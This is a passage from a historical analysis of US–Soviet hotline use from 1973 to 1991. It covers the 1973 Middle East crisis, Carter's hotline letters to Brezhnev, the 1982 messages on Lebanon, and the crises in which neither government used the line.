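Simon and Simon see this as an attempt to restore trust. In their account, Brezhnev had lost confidence in Nixon over the previous three days and turned to the one channel where he could still expect both sides to act as if they trusted each other and to keep the messages confidential. He made no new threats and appealed to what the two men had agreed. On 23 October, too, he had complained of treachery but expressed the hope that Nixon would do everything necessary.

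They list Nixon's press conference among the events that undermined Brezhnev's confidence before he wrote, but the timing makes this doubtful. The press conference ended at about 8 p.m., and Kissinger recalled that the message started to arrive shortly after nine. Brezhnev and his colleagues would have had roughly an hour, at around four in the morning in Moscow, to learn what Nixon had said, decide to answer it, draft a text and start sending it. More likely, they had already prepared the message. The publicity that Brezhnev objected to was probably the alert and the statements that followed on 25 October.

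Anyone who favours the trust reading must also explain why Brezhnev made the same kind of appeal through the embassy. In his warning of 24 October, he wrote of "an understanding with you which we value highly" and presented joint action as a good example for détente. Simon and Simon themselves believe that he expected Nixon to read that letter in a spirit of trust. Such language, even if it is evidence of trust, therefore does not show that trust was specific to the hotline.

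Nixon's reply was courteous but conceded little. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, he promised to ask Israel to let food, medicine and blood through to the trapped army, and to try to have an answer by late that afternoon. He agreed that UN observers should take up their positions quickly, but refused to accept any country's observers if they operated outside the UN. He defended the American reaction by quoting Brezhnev's own statements, which he called "serious words".

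Nixon's message misquoted Brezhnev, who had written of what might follow if Nixon found it impossible to act "jointly"; the message has "promptly" instead. The change removes the offer of joint action and makes the threat sound blunter. It was probably a copying error. Nobody in Washington seems to have noticed, although messages were sent as text to avoid this kind of slip.

The following morning Nixon reported that Israel had allowed a convoy through to the Third Army and that the fighting was almost over. He had met the request several hours before his own deadline. Even so, on 28 October Brezhnev wrote that the week's exchange of messages and American deceit had produced a "crisis of confidence", so any trust the hotline had restored lasted less than two days. Relations between the two men improved after 10 November, when Nixon apologised personally through Dobrynin rather than over the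 hotline.

### Why the crisis ended

Nixon and his defenders credit the alert with changing Brezhnev's position, and the order of events supports them. Brezhnev was proposing troops before the alert and accepted observers the next day. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* for 25 October includes the letter in which Brezhnev told Nixon that he had sent 70 "representatives" to Cairo to monitor the ceasefire and would gladly have them work with an American group. Kissinger, clearly relieved, said he had hoped for such an answer but had not been completely sure of getting it.

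It is less certain that Moscow had been about to send troops. Brezhnev had written only that Moscow would have to consider unilateral steps. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, argues from newly declassified documents that the confrontation was "simply a case of bad crisis management" and not a Soviet attempt to undermine American influence. Dobrynin insisted at the time that there had been no threat, though as Soviet ambassador he had reason to deny one. American radio was reporting large movements of Soviet transport aircraft and ships towards Egypt. According to The Harvard Crimson (1973), Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said on 26 October that most American units would stay ready until Soviet forces returned to normal. American officials evidently thought that Moscow had taken military steps as well as sending the letter.

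Brezhnev's answer of 25 October did not mention the alert. Dobrynin had advised a much harsher response in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*. He recommended accusing Washington of whipping up a nuclear psychosis and publicly demanding an explanation under Article IV of the two countries' recent agreement on preventing nuclear war. He worried most that the world would think the Soviet Union had yielded. We cannot tell whether Brezhnev read this advice in time. He may have kept quiet to avoid admitting that the alert had worked, or because he had never intended to send troops and saw no reason to prolong the quarrel. Either way, Soviet caution explains the letter, and it was probably necessary for a peaceful outcome, since an alert would have been far more dangerous against a government that wanted to call the bluff.

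Egypt's change of request explains Moscow's decision not to send troops at least as well as the alert does. Sadat had asked for Soviet and American forces. Kissinger explained in his memoirs that the message sent to Sadat in Nixon's name at 11:55 p.m. on 24 October was meant to get him to withdraw the invitation to Soviet troops. Egypt then asked for an international force instead, and Moscow lost its best justification for sending troops. The American offer of observers gave Brezhnev an alternative he could accept. These steps and the alert fell within the same few hours, so timing alone does not show which mattered most to him.

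None of them freed the Third Army, whose situation had prompted the warning. That took American pressure on Israel. State Department documents record at least three telephone calls between Kissinger and Dinitz on 26 October before Brezhnev's hotline message reached the Situation Room, and another before Nixon answered it. Kissinger was also in touch with Ismail through the back channel. The United States was therefore already pressing Israel when Brezhnev asked for help, although his message may have made the pressure more urgent.

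The alert may well have discouraged Moscow from sending troops. The crisis ended because Washington stopped Israel from destroying the Egyptian force, and because Egypt and the Soviet Union were willing to accept a UN operation without Soviet troops.

### What Dobrynin and Kissinger could not do

The hotline could do very little that the embassy could not. It was not faster, as Brezhnev's message of 26 October began arriving shortly after nine and reached the Situation Room only at 11:35 p.m., while Dobrynin had read one to Kissinger by telephone and got an immediate answer. It was no more truthful, because the same office was responsible for the American messages on both routes. It also gave neither leader information that his ambassador or minister could not have supplied.

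A hotline message carried more emphasis. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, when the agreement he had negotiated with Kissinger was collapsing, and again on 26 October, when he had reason to distrust Kissinger's assurances. It let him demand an answer from Nixon personally rather than from Kissinger. He received a personal commitment in half an hour the first time and a detailed reply in under an hour and a half the second. His most important message was a letter sent on a night between these two exchanges. He had not thought it needed the extra emphasis of the hotline, and Washington took it more seriously than anything he sent that way.

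## Why did Carter's hotline messages to Brezhnev cause friction?

Jimmy Carter used the hotline to write to Brezhnev about six subjects between March 1977 and December 1980, and he wrote first every time. American and Soviet forces were not close to fighting each other in any of these cases. The first message caused friction because Moscow thought arms talks did not belong on an emergency line. Most of the later friction came from what Carter asked Brezhnev to do.

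| Subject | What Carter wanted | What Brezhnev answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms talks, March 1977 | A friendlier correspondence and a quick partial deal | Nothing by hotline; a businesslike letter through the embassy | The tone improved, but the talks failed that month |
| Lebanon, October 1978 | Soviet support for a ceasefire | He agreed and asked Carter to restrain Israel | Syria declared a ceasefire, after many other contacts |
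| China's attack on Vietnam, February 1979 | Soviet restraint, and an end to suspicions of American collusion | He told Carter to address China instead | Nothing visible |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba, September 1979 | Acceptance of American proposals | He refused | Nothing |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Soviet withdrawal | He refused | Nothing |
| Poland, December 1980 | No Soviet invasion | No answer | The Soviets did not invade, for disputed reasons |

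### An arms-control letter on an emergency line

On 25 February 1977, five weeks after Carter took office, Brezhnev sent him an angry letter (Brezhnev (1977), *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*), which Dobrynin passed to the new Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance. Carter wanted much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than Brezhnev had agreed with President Ford at Vladivostok. According to Carter's memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, Brezhnev also resented Carter's letter to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

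Carter answered on 4 March with a letter that did not need a reply within hours. In *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev* (1977), he complained about Brezhnev's sharp tone and asked him not to doubt his motives. He proposed leaving the two most disputed weapons, cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, for later talks. He also listed ten subjects on which he thought they could agree, including a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers and a ban on mobile intercontinental missiles.

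Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave Dobrynin a copy of the letter the next morning and explained that the White House had sent it overnight on the direct line so that Moscow would receive it during the day. Simon and Simon think Carter also hoped that the hotline's association with trust would make the correspondence friendlier again. Brzezinski's explanation is simpler and dates from the day after the letter, although he later called this use of the line "a novel departure" in his memoirs. Carter also knew that the line was meant for emergencies, since a briefing on 12 January had covered it under emergency procedures.

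Dobrynin told Brzezinski that the letter did little to advance the talks. In his own record of the meeting, he complained about the letter's contents, not the channel. Brezhnev sent his reply of 15 March, a second *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* (1977), through Dobrynin to Vance. Simon and Simon interpret the choice of route as a tacit correction. Relying on Michael Bohn's history of the White House Situation Room and a 1988 New York Times article by Webster Stone, they also report that the Soviets privately and indirectly asked Carter not to use the hotline this way again. No Soviet text of the request is public, so its wording and who made it remain unknown.

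Moscow's objection had little basis in the 1963 memorandum and was hard to reconcile with Kosygin's offer at Glassboro. But the Soviets treated every hotline message as urgent, so the Americans' use of the line for overnight delivery is enough to explain the objection.

Before Vance flew to Moscow at the end of March, Carter wrote Brezhnev a short note by hand, as Vance and Brzezinski had suggested. Brezhnev still rejected the American proposals as "unconstructive and one-sided", and he did not make the counterproposal that Vance had expected.

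### Cooperation over Lebanon

In early October 1978 Syrian forces were shelling East Beirut in a battle with Christian militias that had Israeli support. Vance gave Carter a list of twelve possible initiatives. Carter wrote on it, "There don't seem to be any really good ideas," according to the Office of the Historian. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then proposed a ceasefire. Carter backed the plan on 5 October and used the hotline to ask Brezhnev to support it.

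Convenience was again the reason for using the hotline. In the State Department's *July–December 1978*, Brzezinski recommends it so that the message would be "in Brezhnev's hands at opening of business tomorrow". The embassy could also have delivered the message by then. At 9:30 the next morning, the American chargé d'affaires, Jack Matlock, was at the Kremlin handing a letter from Carter to Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, who happened to be in Moscow.

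Brezhnev replied the same day, agreeing that all sides must stop fighting at once and asking Carter to restrain Israel. Carter told his staff to have Vance share the reply with the Israelis and "strongly urge them to desist". On 6 October the Security Council called for a ceasefire, and Syria declared one the next day. Brezhnev's support probably helped, since Syria was his ally and Assad was his guest. But Giscard and Carter had both appealed to Assad, and Vance had warned the Israeli defence minister against intervening, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hotline message.

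There is no sign that Moscow complained about Carter's hotline message on Lebanon, although Lebanon, like the arms talks, was not a superpower emergency. Both governments wanted the fighting to stop, and each had an ally to restrain. Carter's admission that he had little influence over Syria also allowed Brezhnev to help without conceding anything. Relations were fairly good at the time. Later that month, in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance described a long statement by Brezhnev as moderate in tone and hopeful about relations with the United States. But the two governments agreed on little in the Middle East. After Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, Brezhnev complained to the Americans that Israel was in effect waging war in Lebanon, according to the Office of the Historian.

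### China's attack on Vietnam

China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, on 17 February 1979, soon after its vice premier, Deng Xiaoping, visited Washington. Deng had told Carter during the visit that Vietnam needed an "appropriate lesson", as Deng reminded him in *Oral Message From Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping to President Carter*. Carter therefore had good reason to expect Moscow to suspect him of approving the attack. Simon and Simon quote the record of a White House meeting at which Carter felt that "his word of honor was at stake" and wanted to calm Soviet fears.

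Carter intended his message to reassure Brezhnev, but it became largely a warning and did not deny collusion. In *Message From President Carter to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, he wrote that the United States had objected to the attack and urged China to withdraw. He also blamed Vietnam, because it had invaded Kampuchea (Cambodia), and asked the Soviet Union not to send forces to Vietnamese bases such as Cam Ranh Bay.

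Brezhnev's answer reached Carter in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. Brezhnev welcomed the American opposition to the attack but wrote that Carter should direct his appeal for restraint to China. He also asked whether the attack had followed Deng's visit so closely by coincidence. Dobrynin later insisted that this suspicion was not just propaganda. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he points out that Deng had talked about his plans while in the United States and that Washington had not responded. Carter could have addressed the suspicion by telling Brezhnev what he had said to Deng, but that would have meant admitting he knew an attack was likely.

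Officials spent most of a meeting drafting an approach to Moscow, probably this message. Michel Oksenberg, who handled China on Brzezinski's staff, wrote afterward in *Memorandum From Michel Oksenberg of the National Security Council Staff* that it felt like "an exercise of futility".

China announced on 5 March that it would withdraw and completed the withdrawal on the 16th, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1979 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). The Soviet Union sent long-range bombers to the region but did not fight. Time's *In China's punitive war against Viet Nam, who was punishing whom?* reported no open Soviet move into Cam Ranh Bay after one week of war. No evidence links Soviet caution to Carter's message, and one week is too short to judge Moscow's intentions for the base.

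### The brigade in Cuba

The quarrel over Cuba began in the late summer of 1979, when Washington announced that it had discovered a Soviet combat brigade on the island. The brigade had in fact been there since 1962. Simon and Simon found that Brzezinski had privately told Carter that American intelligence was at fault, not Soviet deception. Carter was unpopular and needed to look firm. On 25 September he asked Brezhnev to accept proposals that Vance had made to Gromyko, and insisted that American concern was genuine.

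The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that translates Soviet documents, has the Politburo's papers on the reply in *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979). "My advice to you: drop this version," Brezhnev told Carter. He wrote that the unit was a training centre and would stay. The Politburo approved the letter on 27 September but ordered Brezhnev to clear it with Fidel Castro first, which delayed the hotline message. A note in the margin marks one paragraph as conditional on Castro's opinion. That paragraph appears in the letter Washington received, so Castro presumably had no objection.

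The file contains only one American text, which matches Carter's message of 25 September. That makes a second message on Cuba less likely.

### Afghanistan in private and on television

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan on 25 December 1979 and killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. According to the State Department, Carter approved covert weapons deliveries to the Afghan insurgents two days later. So he had begun to retaliate before he heard from Brezhnev, and his own message was more a rebuke than an attempt to negotiate. Vance later wrote that the aim was to make Moscow face consequences.

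Carter (1979) called the invasion a clear threat to peace and a possible turning point in US–Soviet relations. He refused to accept that Afghan leaders had invited the troops, demanded that the troops leave, and warned that relations would suffer worldwide if they stayed. UPI (1979) reported that he sent the message on Friday 28 December, but Brezhnev's reply refers to a message of 29 December. Both dates can be correct if the message left Washington late on Friday, when it was already Saturday in Moscow.

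Brezhnev's reply arrived early on Saturday, Washington time. The Politburo had approved the text, which the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979) reproduces. Brezhnev objected to Carter's "immoderate tone" and wrote that the matter concerned only the Soviet Union and Afghanistan. He promised to withdraw the troops once the reasons for sending them had gone, and advised Carter to help stop armed incursions into Afghanistan from outside. In the version that reached Washington, he also asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing warships near Iran.

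Carter soon made the quarrel public. UPI reported the message and the reply's arrival on 29 December, after a White House lunch at which Carter had given reporters his views on condition that they not name him. On 31 December he discussed the reply in an interview with ABC News. Simon and Simon quote him as saying that Brezhnev was "not telling the facts accurately". By contrast, in 1967 the two governments had confirmed only that the line was in use.

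Fourteen months earlier, Carter had also intended to share Brezhnev's letter on Lebanon with the Israelis, because it supported a ceasefire that both leaders favoured. In the interview, he used Brezhnev's reply on Afghanistan as evidence against him. This gave Brezhnev good reason to be more guarded the next time, but it cannot explain the hostility of the reply, which Brezhnev had sent two days before the interview.

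### The warning on Poland

Moscow had objected to Carter's use of the hotline for the 1977 letter, but Brzezinski later used the letter as a precedent. In December 1980 the Soviet Union seemed ready to invade Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. Brzezinski wanted to warn Brezhnev over the hotline that an invasion would damage relations. Although there was no direct superpower crisis, he argued that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations" (quoted in Simon and Simon), and Carter agreed.

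The message of 3 December was only 134 words long. Carter told Brezhnev that a public statement on Poland was coming. He promised not to exploit the crisis at the expense of legitimate Soviet security interests, wrote that the Poles should settle their own affairs, and warned against the use of force. The White House published the statement the same day. Carter had also alerted European leaders and the Chinese and Indian governments, according to Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising*.

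According to the Office of the Historian, Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, a CIA source on the Polish General Staff, reported on 4 December that 18 divisions, 15 of them Soviet, would invade on 8 December. But the Soviet leaders had put off a final decision until the Warsaw Pact met in Moscow on 5 December. There the Polish party leader, Stanislaw Kania, told the meeting that he was preparing for martial law and the arrest of Solidarity's leaders. His allies agreed to let him try. By 11 December the Politburo had decided to wait.

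The message arrived two days before that meeting, so it could have influenced the outcome. The best evidence that Western pressure mattered is a report Brzezinski gave Carter on 19 December. A secret source had said that Moscow postponed the invasion mainly because Western publicity had convinced it that the West would retaliate "massively" with sanctions. This was one source's account, reported by an adviser who had recommended the warning. Mikhail Suslov, who led the Politburo's commission on Poland, gave his colleagues a different reason, that the Polish leaders understood the danger and could deal with it themselves.

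The two explanations are compatible, because fear of sanctions would have made Kania's offer more attractive. But the source credited the public campaign, and Carter made much the same threat on the hotline as in his public statement. The private message may have added some reassurance, but it is unlikely to have changed the decision by itself.

Carter repeated the public warning on 7 December in *Situation in Poland White House Statement* (1980). The Office of the Historian mentions cables to allies, NATO and the United Nations that day, but not the second hotline message that Simon and Simon suspect was sent.

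Brezhnev never answered. Simon and Simon believe that he could finally ignore Carter, who had lost the election a month earlier, without endangering the hotline. They cite evidence that Soviet leaders had written Carter off by about November 1979 and argue that the Soviets kept replying only to protect the hotline. They may be right, but notice of a forthcoming press statement hardly needs a reply, and Brezhnev could not have given the assurance Carter wanted without accepting that Poland was an American concern.

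### Did misuse of the line make the letters hostile?

Simon and Simon explain the whole correspondence by arguing that Carter broke the hotline's unwritten rules until Brezhnev stopped following them too. They treat the two leaders as a very small community whose members have to write as if they trusted each other. Neither leader can expel the other without destroying the community, so each has few ways to punish a breach.

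To test this, they drew on earlier research to list hope, confidence, warmth and empathy as signs of trust, and anger, suspicion, frustration and a wish to dominate as signs of distrust. They then looked in each letter for open statements of feeling and for indirect signs such as loaded words and repetition. For example, they counted Carter's use of "our governments" in the message on Lebanon as fellow feeling, and his contrast between "my government" and "the Soviet Union" over Afghanistan as distance. They coded the letters independently, settled the few differences by discussion, and checked their results against memoirs and government papers.

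They judged the leaders' conduct separately, by whether the two men kept the line to themselves, kept it private, saved it for superpower emergencies and wrote with a will to cooperate. In their view, none of the six exchanges concerned a superpower emergency, and the last four lacked a will to cooperate. Carter broke the privacy rule over Afghanistan and Poland. They concluded that Brezhnev at first corrected Carter quietly, then began to answer in kind, and finally ignored him. Repeated breaches had worn down the two men's shared expectations about the line.

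The letters did become angrier, but Brezhnev sent Carter only four known hotline messages, all within 15 months, and one was the friendly reply on Lebanon. Simon and Simon call their study exploratory and advise caution. They coded the letters themselves, knowing who had written each one and what had happened next, and they give no figure for how often they agreed with each other. Other readers might have scored some passages differently. They write that distrust dominated Brezhnev's letter on Vietnam, for example, but do not mention that he began by welcoming the American position.

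It is also unclear whose feelings Simon and Simon measured, because a State Department official drafted Carter's message on Lebanon and the Politburo approved Brezhnev's replies on Cuba and Afghanistan. They read Brezhnev's letter on Cuba as an expression of his true feelings, and its line "I repeat, there is a military training center in Cuba" as anger. But in the Politburo's draft, that line opens the paragraph that depended on Castro's approval, so the Politburo may have included it to reassure Havana that Moscow would not trade the troops away.

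Neither misuse of the line nor Carter's tone explains why the exchange over Lebanon was friendly and those over Afghanistan and Cuba were hostile. By Simon and Simon's scoring, Lebanon and Afghanistan both failed the emergency test. They rate Carter's message on Cuba as close to exemplary in its warmth, yet Brezhnev rejected it. They argue that the warmth seemed insincere beside the demand. If so, the demand was the problem, and Brezhnev would probably have refused it even if Dobrynin had delivered it in a letter.

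The friction seems to have come mainly from policy disputes. Brezhnev cooperated when he and Carter wanted the same thing, and he resisted when Carter asked him to change Soviet policy. His first angry letter, in February 1977, came before Carter had used the hotline. By the end of 1979 he had more to be angry about. A Soviet list of grievances published by the Wilson Center (1980) includes NATO's decision to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe and Carter's five-year military build-up.

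The request not to repeat the 1977 message is the strongest evidence that the choice of channel caused friction in its own right. Testing whether that choice also made the later hotline letters more hostile would require readers to compare them with the letters Carter and Brezhnev sent through their embassies in the same months, without knowing which were which. If both sets became hostile at the same rate, the hotline had little effect on their tone.

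## How was the line used from 1981 to 1991, and which dangerous moments passed without it?

Brezhnev did not answer Carter's last hotline message, but he used the line again on 9 and 10 June 1982, when he sent Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, two messages about Israel's invasion of Lebanon. These are the best-documented hotline messages of the 1980s. Several more dangerous moments came before and after them, but no one has found a hotline message from any of those moments.

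### Poland under martial law

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and began arresting members of Solidarity. Reagan at first wanted to "quarantine the Soviets & Poland with no trade, or communications across their borders", according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Discusses the crisis in Poland*. But on 23 December he wrote to Brezhnev.

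Reagan's advisers had spent three days arguing about what to do. According to the Office of the Historian, Haig, now Secretary of State, wanted restraint and limited economic sanctions. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the UN, wanted a long rhetorical campaign against Moscow and measures to cripple construction of the Siberian pipeline. Reagan thought he could use the letter to offer Brezhnev more trade if the repression eased and threaten him with less if it continued. He approved it on 23 December and announced it on television that evening. He wrote in his diary that he had "said more in the letters" than he would in the speech.

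Reagan (1981) summarised the letter point by point for the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. In the letter, he rejected in advance the argument that Poland was an internal matter, citing Soviet military exercises on the Polish border and a threatening letter that the Soviet party had sent the Polish leaders in June. He asked Moscow to let the Poles begin reconciliation and to make its position clear within days. If the repression went on, the United States would take "concrete measures affecting the full range of our relationship". He also reassured Moscow that he did not intend to dictate a change in the balance of political forces in Europe, and that he recognised the Soviet Union's interest in a stable Poland.

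The threat was partly a bluff. Reagan told Brezhnev that going ahead with the two countries' agenda, including arms control, would depend on Soviet conduct, but he told Thatcher that he did not, for the moment, plan to put arms control at risk.

Brezhnev's answer to Reagan's letter arrived on Christmas Day. Reagan (1981) summed it up in *Diary Entry*: "It seems we're intervening in Poland and he's upset about it." In public he called it "negative", but *Sunday December 27, 1981* (Ultimate70s, 1981), a digest of New York Times stories, also quotes an official who thought it left room for discussion. On 29 December Reagan announced sanctions against the Soviet Union. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1981), he blamed Moscow for the crackdown, which he said was continuing despite his letter.

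It is uncertain whether either letter went over the hotline. FRUS calls Reagan's message a letter in its account of the White House debate and names no channel. The reply came within two days, over Christmas, which suggests a fast route, but the embassies could also have delivered it that quickly. Reagan did not keep the correspondence private. He announced his letter on television and sent parallel summaries to the NATO allies, Spain, Australia, Japan and New Zealand. The leaders did exchange letters in December 1981, so Crypto Museum's entry for that year is not necessarily a misdated reference to Carter's 1980 warning. A transmission time on the American copy, or a matching entry in the hotline operators' log, would settle whether the hotline was used.

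### Brezhnev's two messages on Lebanon

Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982. The hotline log shows that Moscow sent Reagan a message three days later, between 4:02 and 4:16 a.m. Washington time. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, Brezhnev accused Israel of waging a regular war against a sovereign country. Its troops had crossed the lines of the UN force in Lebanon and ignored a unanimous Security Council resolution. He held the United States particularly responsible for stopping the attack because it had "major possibilities of influencing Israel".

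Near the end, Brezhnev warned that Lebanon was close to the Soviet Union's southern borders, in a region "where we have no shortage of friends", and that unless the war stopped immediately the consequences "may prove unpredictable". The warning was much milder than Kosygin's ultimatum of June 1967 or Brezhnev's own letter of 24 October 1973, with no mention of military steps and no deadline.

A handwritten note on the American copy credits the translation to Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who was the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff and one of its hard-liners. Pipes distrusted Brezhnev but seems to have translated his words scrupulously. His English is literal to the point of awkwardness, and he put words he had added in brackets.

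Reagan answered about ten hours later. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1981–January 1983* records that his reply was sent to Moscow at 2:20 p.m. Washington time. The source note does not name the hotline, but the reply is in the same file as Brezhnev's hotline messages, so it was probably sent over the hotline too. Johnson had taken 51 minutes to answer Kosygin's ultimatum. Reagan was travelling in Europe that week, which may explain some of the delay, and Brezhnev's message was less urgent than Kosygin's.

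The war widened while Moscow waited. On June 9, 1982, more than 90 Israeli jets attacked Syria's anti-aircraft missiles in the Bekaa valley and reportedly shot down between 16 and 22 Syrian fighters, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, June 9, 1982* (1982). Reagan's envoy, Philip Habib, was in Damascus at the time, delivering an Israeli message.

Brezhnev wrote again on 10 June. Although his ally Syria had just suffered a serious defeat, this message was calmer than his first. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Haig to President Reagan*, Haig described it as moderate and without "any hint of threat or bluster". But Brezhnev did accuse Habib of obstructing the search for peace, perhaps because of the timing of Habib's visit to Damascus, and claimed that Washington had known of the Israeli attack in advance.

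Israel announced a ceasefire from noon on 11 June and, when fighting with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) continued, a second one from the evening of the 12th. Reagan replied to Brezhnev only then, through the American embassy in Moscow. In the reply, published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Reagan promised to keep using his influence with Israel and asked Brezhnev to restrain Syria and the PLO. He defended Habib and called the claim about advance knowledge "totally without foundation". An American diplomat handed the letter to the Soviet foreign ministry on 13 June. The telegram refers to Brezhnev's letter as a "Molink message", which confirms that it had reached Washington over the hotline.

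Crypto Museum's unsupported entry for 1982 is therefore correct, and Lebanon is the tenth episode with certain evidence. Brezhnev's two messages raise the minimum number of hotline messages from 39 to 41, or to 42 if Reagan's reply of 9 June is counted.

It is harder to tell whether Brezhnev's messages achieved anything. Reagan did press Israel, and JTA's *Reagan Sends Begin Message Asking Immediate Cease Fire, Israeli Withdrawal from Lebanon* reports that Israeli analysts attributed this to Soviet pressure, because Reagan was supposedly about to meet Brezhnev. No such meeting took place. American officials denied that Reagan had consulted Brezhnev before writing to Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin, but Reagan's spokesman admitted that the two governments were in contact and that Washington was seeking help.

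Reagan had his own reasons to want a ceasefire, and the United States had already voted for one in the Security Council. The Soviets had also taken little action to back up Brezhnev's messages. They had not mounted a major resupply effort or dramatically changed the readiness of their forces, and Haig thought it striking that they had done so little for Syria and the PLO. Israel had destroyed the Syrian missiles before it agreed to stop. The messages may have added to the urgency in Washington, but nothing in the American papers suggests that they changed Reagan's policy.

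A month later Brezhnev had a more direct reason to worry about a clash between the superpowers, because Reagan had offered to send Marines to help evacuate the PLO from Beirut. Brezhnev warned him against it in a letter, but this time Dobrynin delivered it by hand to the State Department, on 7 July. According to JTA's *Brezhnev's Warning to Reagan Against U.S. Troops in Lebanon*, he reportedly wrote that the Soviet Union would have to base its policy on the presence of American troops. The State Department confirmed the letter to reporters the next day. Some observers thought Brezhnev was really telling the PLO not to leave Beirut. If they were right, the hotline would have been the wrong choice, because the PLO would not have heard about the warning.

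The Office of the Historian notes that Reagan's letters to Brezhnev in July and August also went through the embassy. The White House asked the State Department to cable the text of the first letter and send the signed original by diplomatic pouch. The two leaders evidently saw no need for the hotline in a dispute that lasted weeks, even one that involved American troops.

### The Gulf War and the telephone

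There is less evidence for the rest of the decade. Simon's account of a stray Soviet missile in 1984 probably refers to an incident on 28 December, when a missile fired from the Barents Sea crossed northern Norway and came down in Finland. Moscow apologised to both countries. The fact that the incident happened does not show that Moscow wrote to Washington about it over the hotline. There is better evidence for Gorbachev's letter of 1986, although it did not concern a crisis.

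People who reported that the hotline was used in the Gulf War of 1991 most likely confused it with telephone calls. In January, Secretary of State James Baker telephoned the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, about an hour before the American air campaign against Iraq began. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev spoke by telephone afterwards, and did so repeatedly in late February, when Gorbachev was trying to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal to avert a ground war. Bush did not accept his terms, and the ground attack went ahead.

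No hotline text from the war is known. To count the episode as a use of the hotline, we would need such a text or an entry in the operators' log from Bush's presidential library.

By speaking on the telephone, Bush and Gorbachev accepted the risks of mistranslation and haste that had counted against a telephone in 1963. They knew each other and were not threatening each other, so a clumsy phrase could do less damage, and either man could immediately ask what the other had meant.

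### Silence when another channel worked better

Miller points out that decision makers can ignore a hotline if that suits them, as both governments did in the weeks before the 1967 war. But leaders who did not use the line had not always decided against it. Sometimes one side did not know there was anything to discuss, sometimes it knew but preferred to say nothing, and sometimes it had a better way to send the message.

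| Event | Known contact between the governments | Most likely reason for not using the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Dobrynin told Johnson in person | Moscow had a better channel |
| False missile warnings in the United States, November 1979 and June 1980 | Brezhnev complained about the first one afterwards | Washington found the error within minutes, and Moscow did not know of it |
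| Korean airliner, September 1983 | Embassies, then a meeting of foreign ministers | Moscow did not want to admit what had happened |
| Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | None known about the exercise | Washington did not know that Moscow was alarmed |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | A short public statement, then an American offer of help | Moscow did not want to admit what had happened |
| Moscow coup, August 1991 | A letter from the plotters through the Soviet ambassador | Washington did not want to recognise the plotters |

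The invasion of Czechoslovakia is the clearest case of another channel serving better than the hotline. On the evening of 20 August 1968, Dobrynin asked to see Johnson urgently and read him a statement. It said that Soviet and allied troops were entering the country, supposedly at the request of its government, and that Moscow hoped this would not damage relations with the United States. The troops had begun crossing the border about two hours earlier. Johnson did not object at first, and turned the conversation to a visit to the Soviet Union that he was looking forward to announcing the next morning. He dropped the announcement after his advisers met later that evening.

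A hotline message could have carried the same assurance, but the visit let Dobrynin watch Johnson's reaction and report it. A polite visit by an ambassador also suited a government that wanted the invasion to look like a matter within its own alliance, while a message on an emergency line would have suggested that it was something more. Johnson had no intention of fighting for Czechoslovakia, so the main danger, which Dobrynin dealt with in a few minutes, was that Washington might mistake the troop movements for the start of an attack on Western Europe.

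During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, it was unclear for three days who headed the Soviet government. The 1963 memorandum had set up a line between two heads of government but made no provision for doubt about who they were. The plotters held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his telephones. Bush tried to call him and could not get through. Gennady Yanayev, the vice president who had claimed Gorbachev's powers, sent Bush a letter through the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

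The hotline terminal in Moscow was presumably still working, but a message to it would have gone to the plotters or to officials taking their orders. Writing to Yanayev as the Soviet leader would also have strengthened his claim to the position. Bush instead telephoned Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance from the parliament building. The line existed for dangers like the uncertainty over who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, but Bush could learn more from Yeltsin than from anyone who might have answered a hotline message.

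### Silence when Moscow had something to hide

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Boeing 747 had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. Moscow first claimed the aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, and took almost a week to admit that its fighter had stopped the flight. The American government demanded an explanation through the Soviet embassy. On 8 September Secretary of State George Shultz and Gromyko met in Madrid and quarrelled.

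A hotline message would have been useless during the flight. The airliner was off course for more than five hours, but the American authorities did not realise it was lost, and Soviet air defence officers took it for a spy plane and did not ask whether it was an airliner. Even if they had asked over the hotline, the question would have had to pass through both leaderships before reaching anyone who knew which airliners were over the Pacific. Air traffic controllers could have identified the plane much faster. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed on direct communications between their controllers in the North Pacific.

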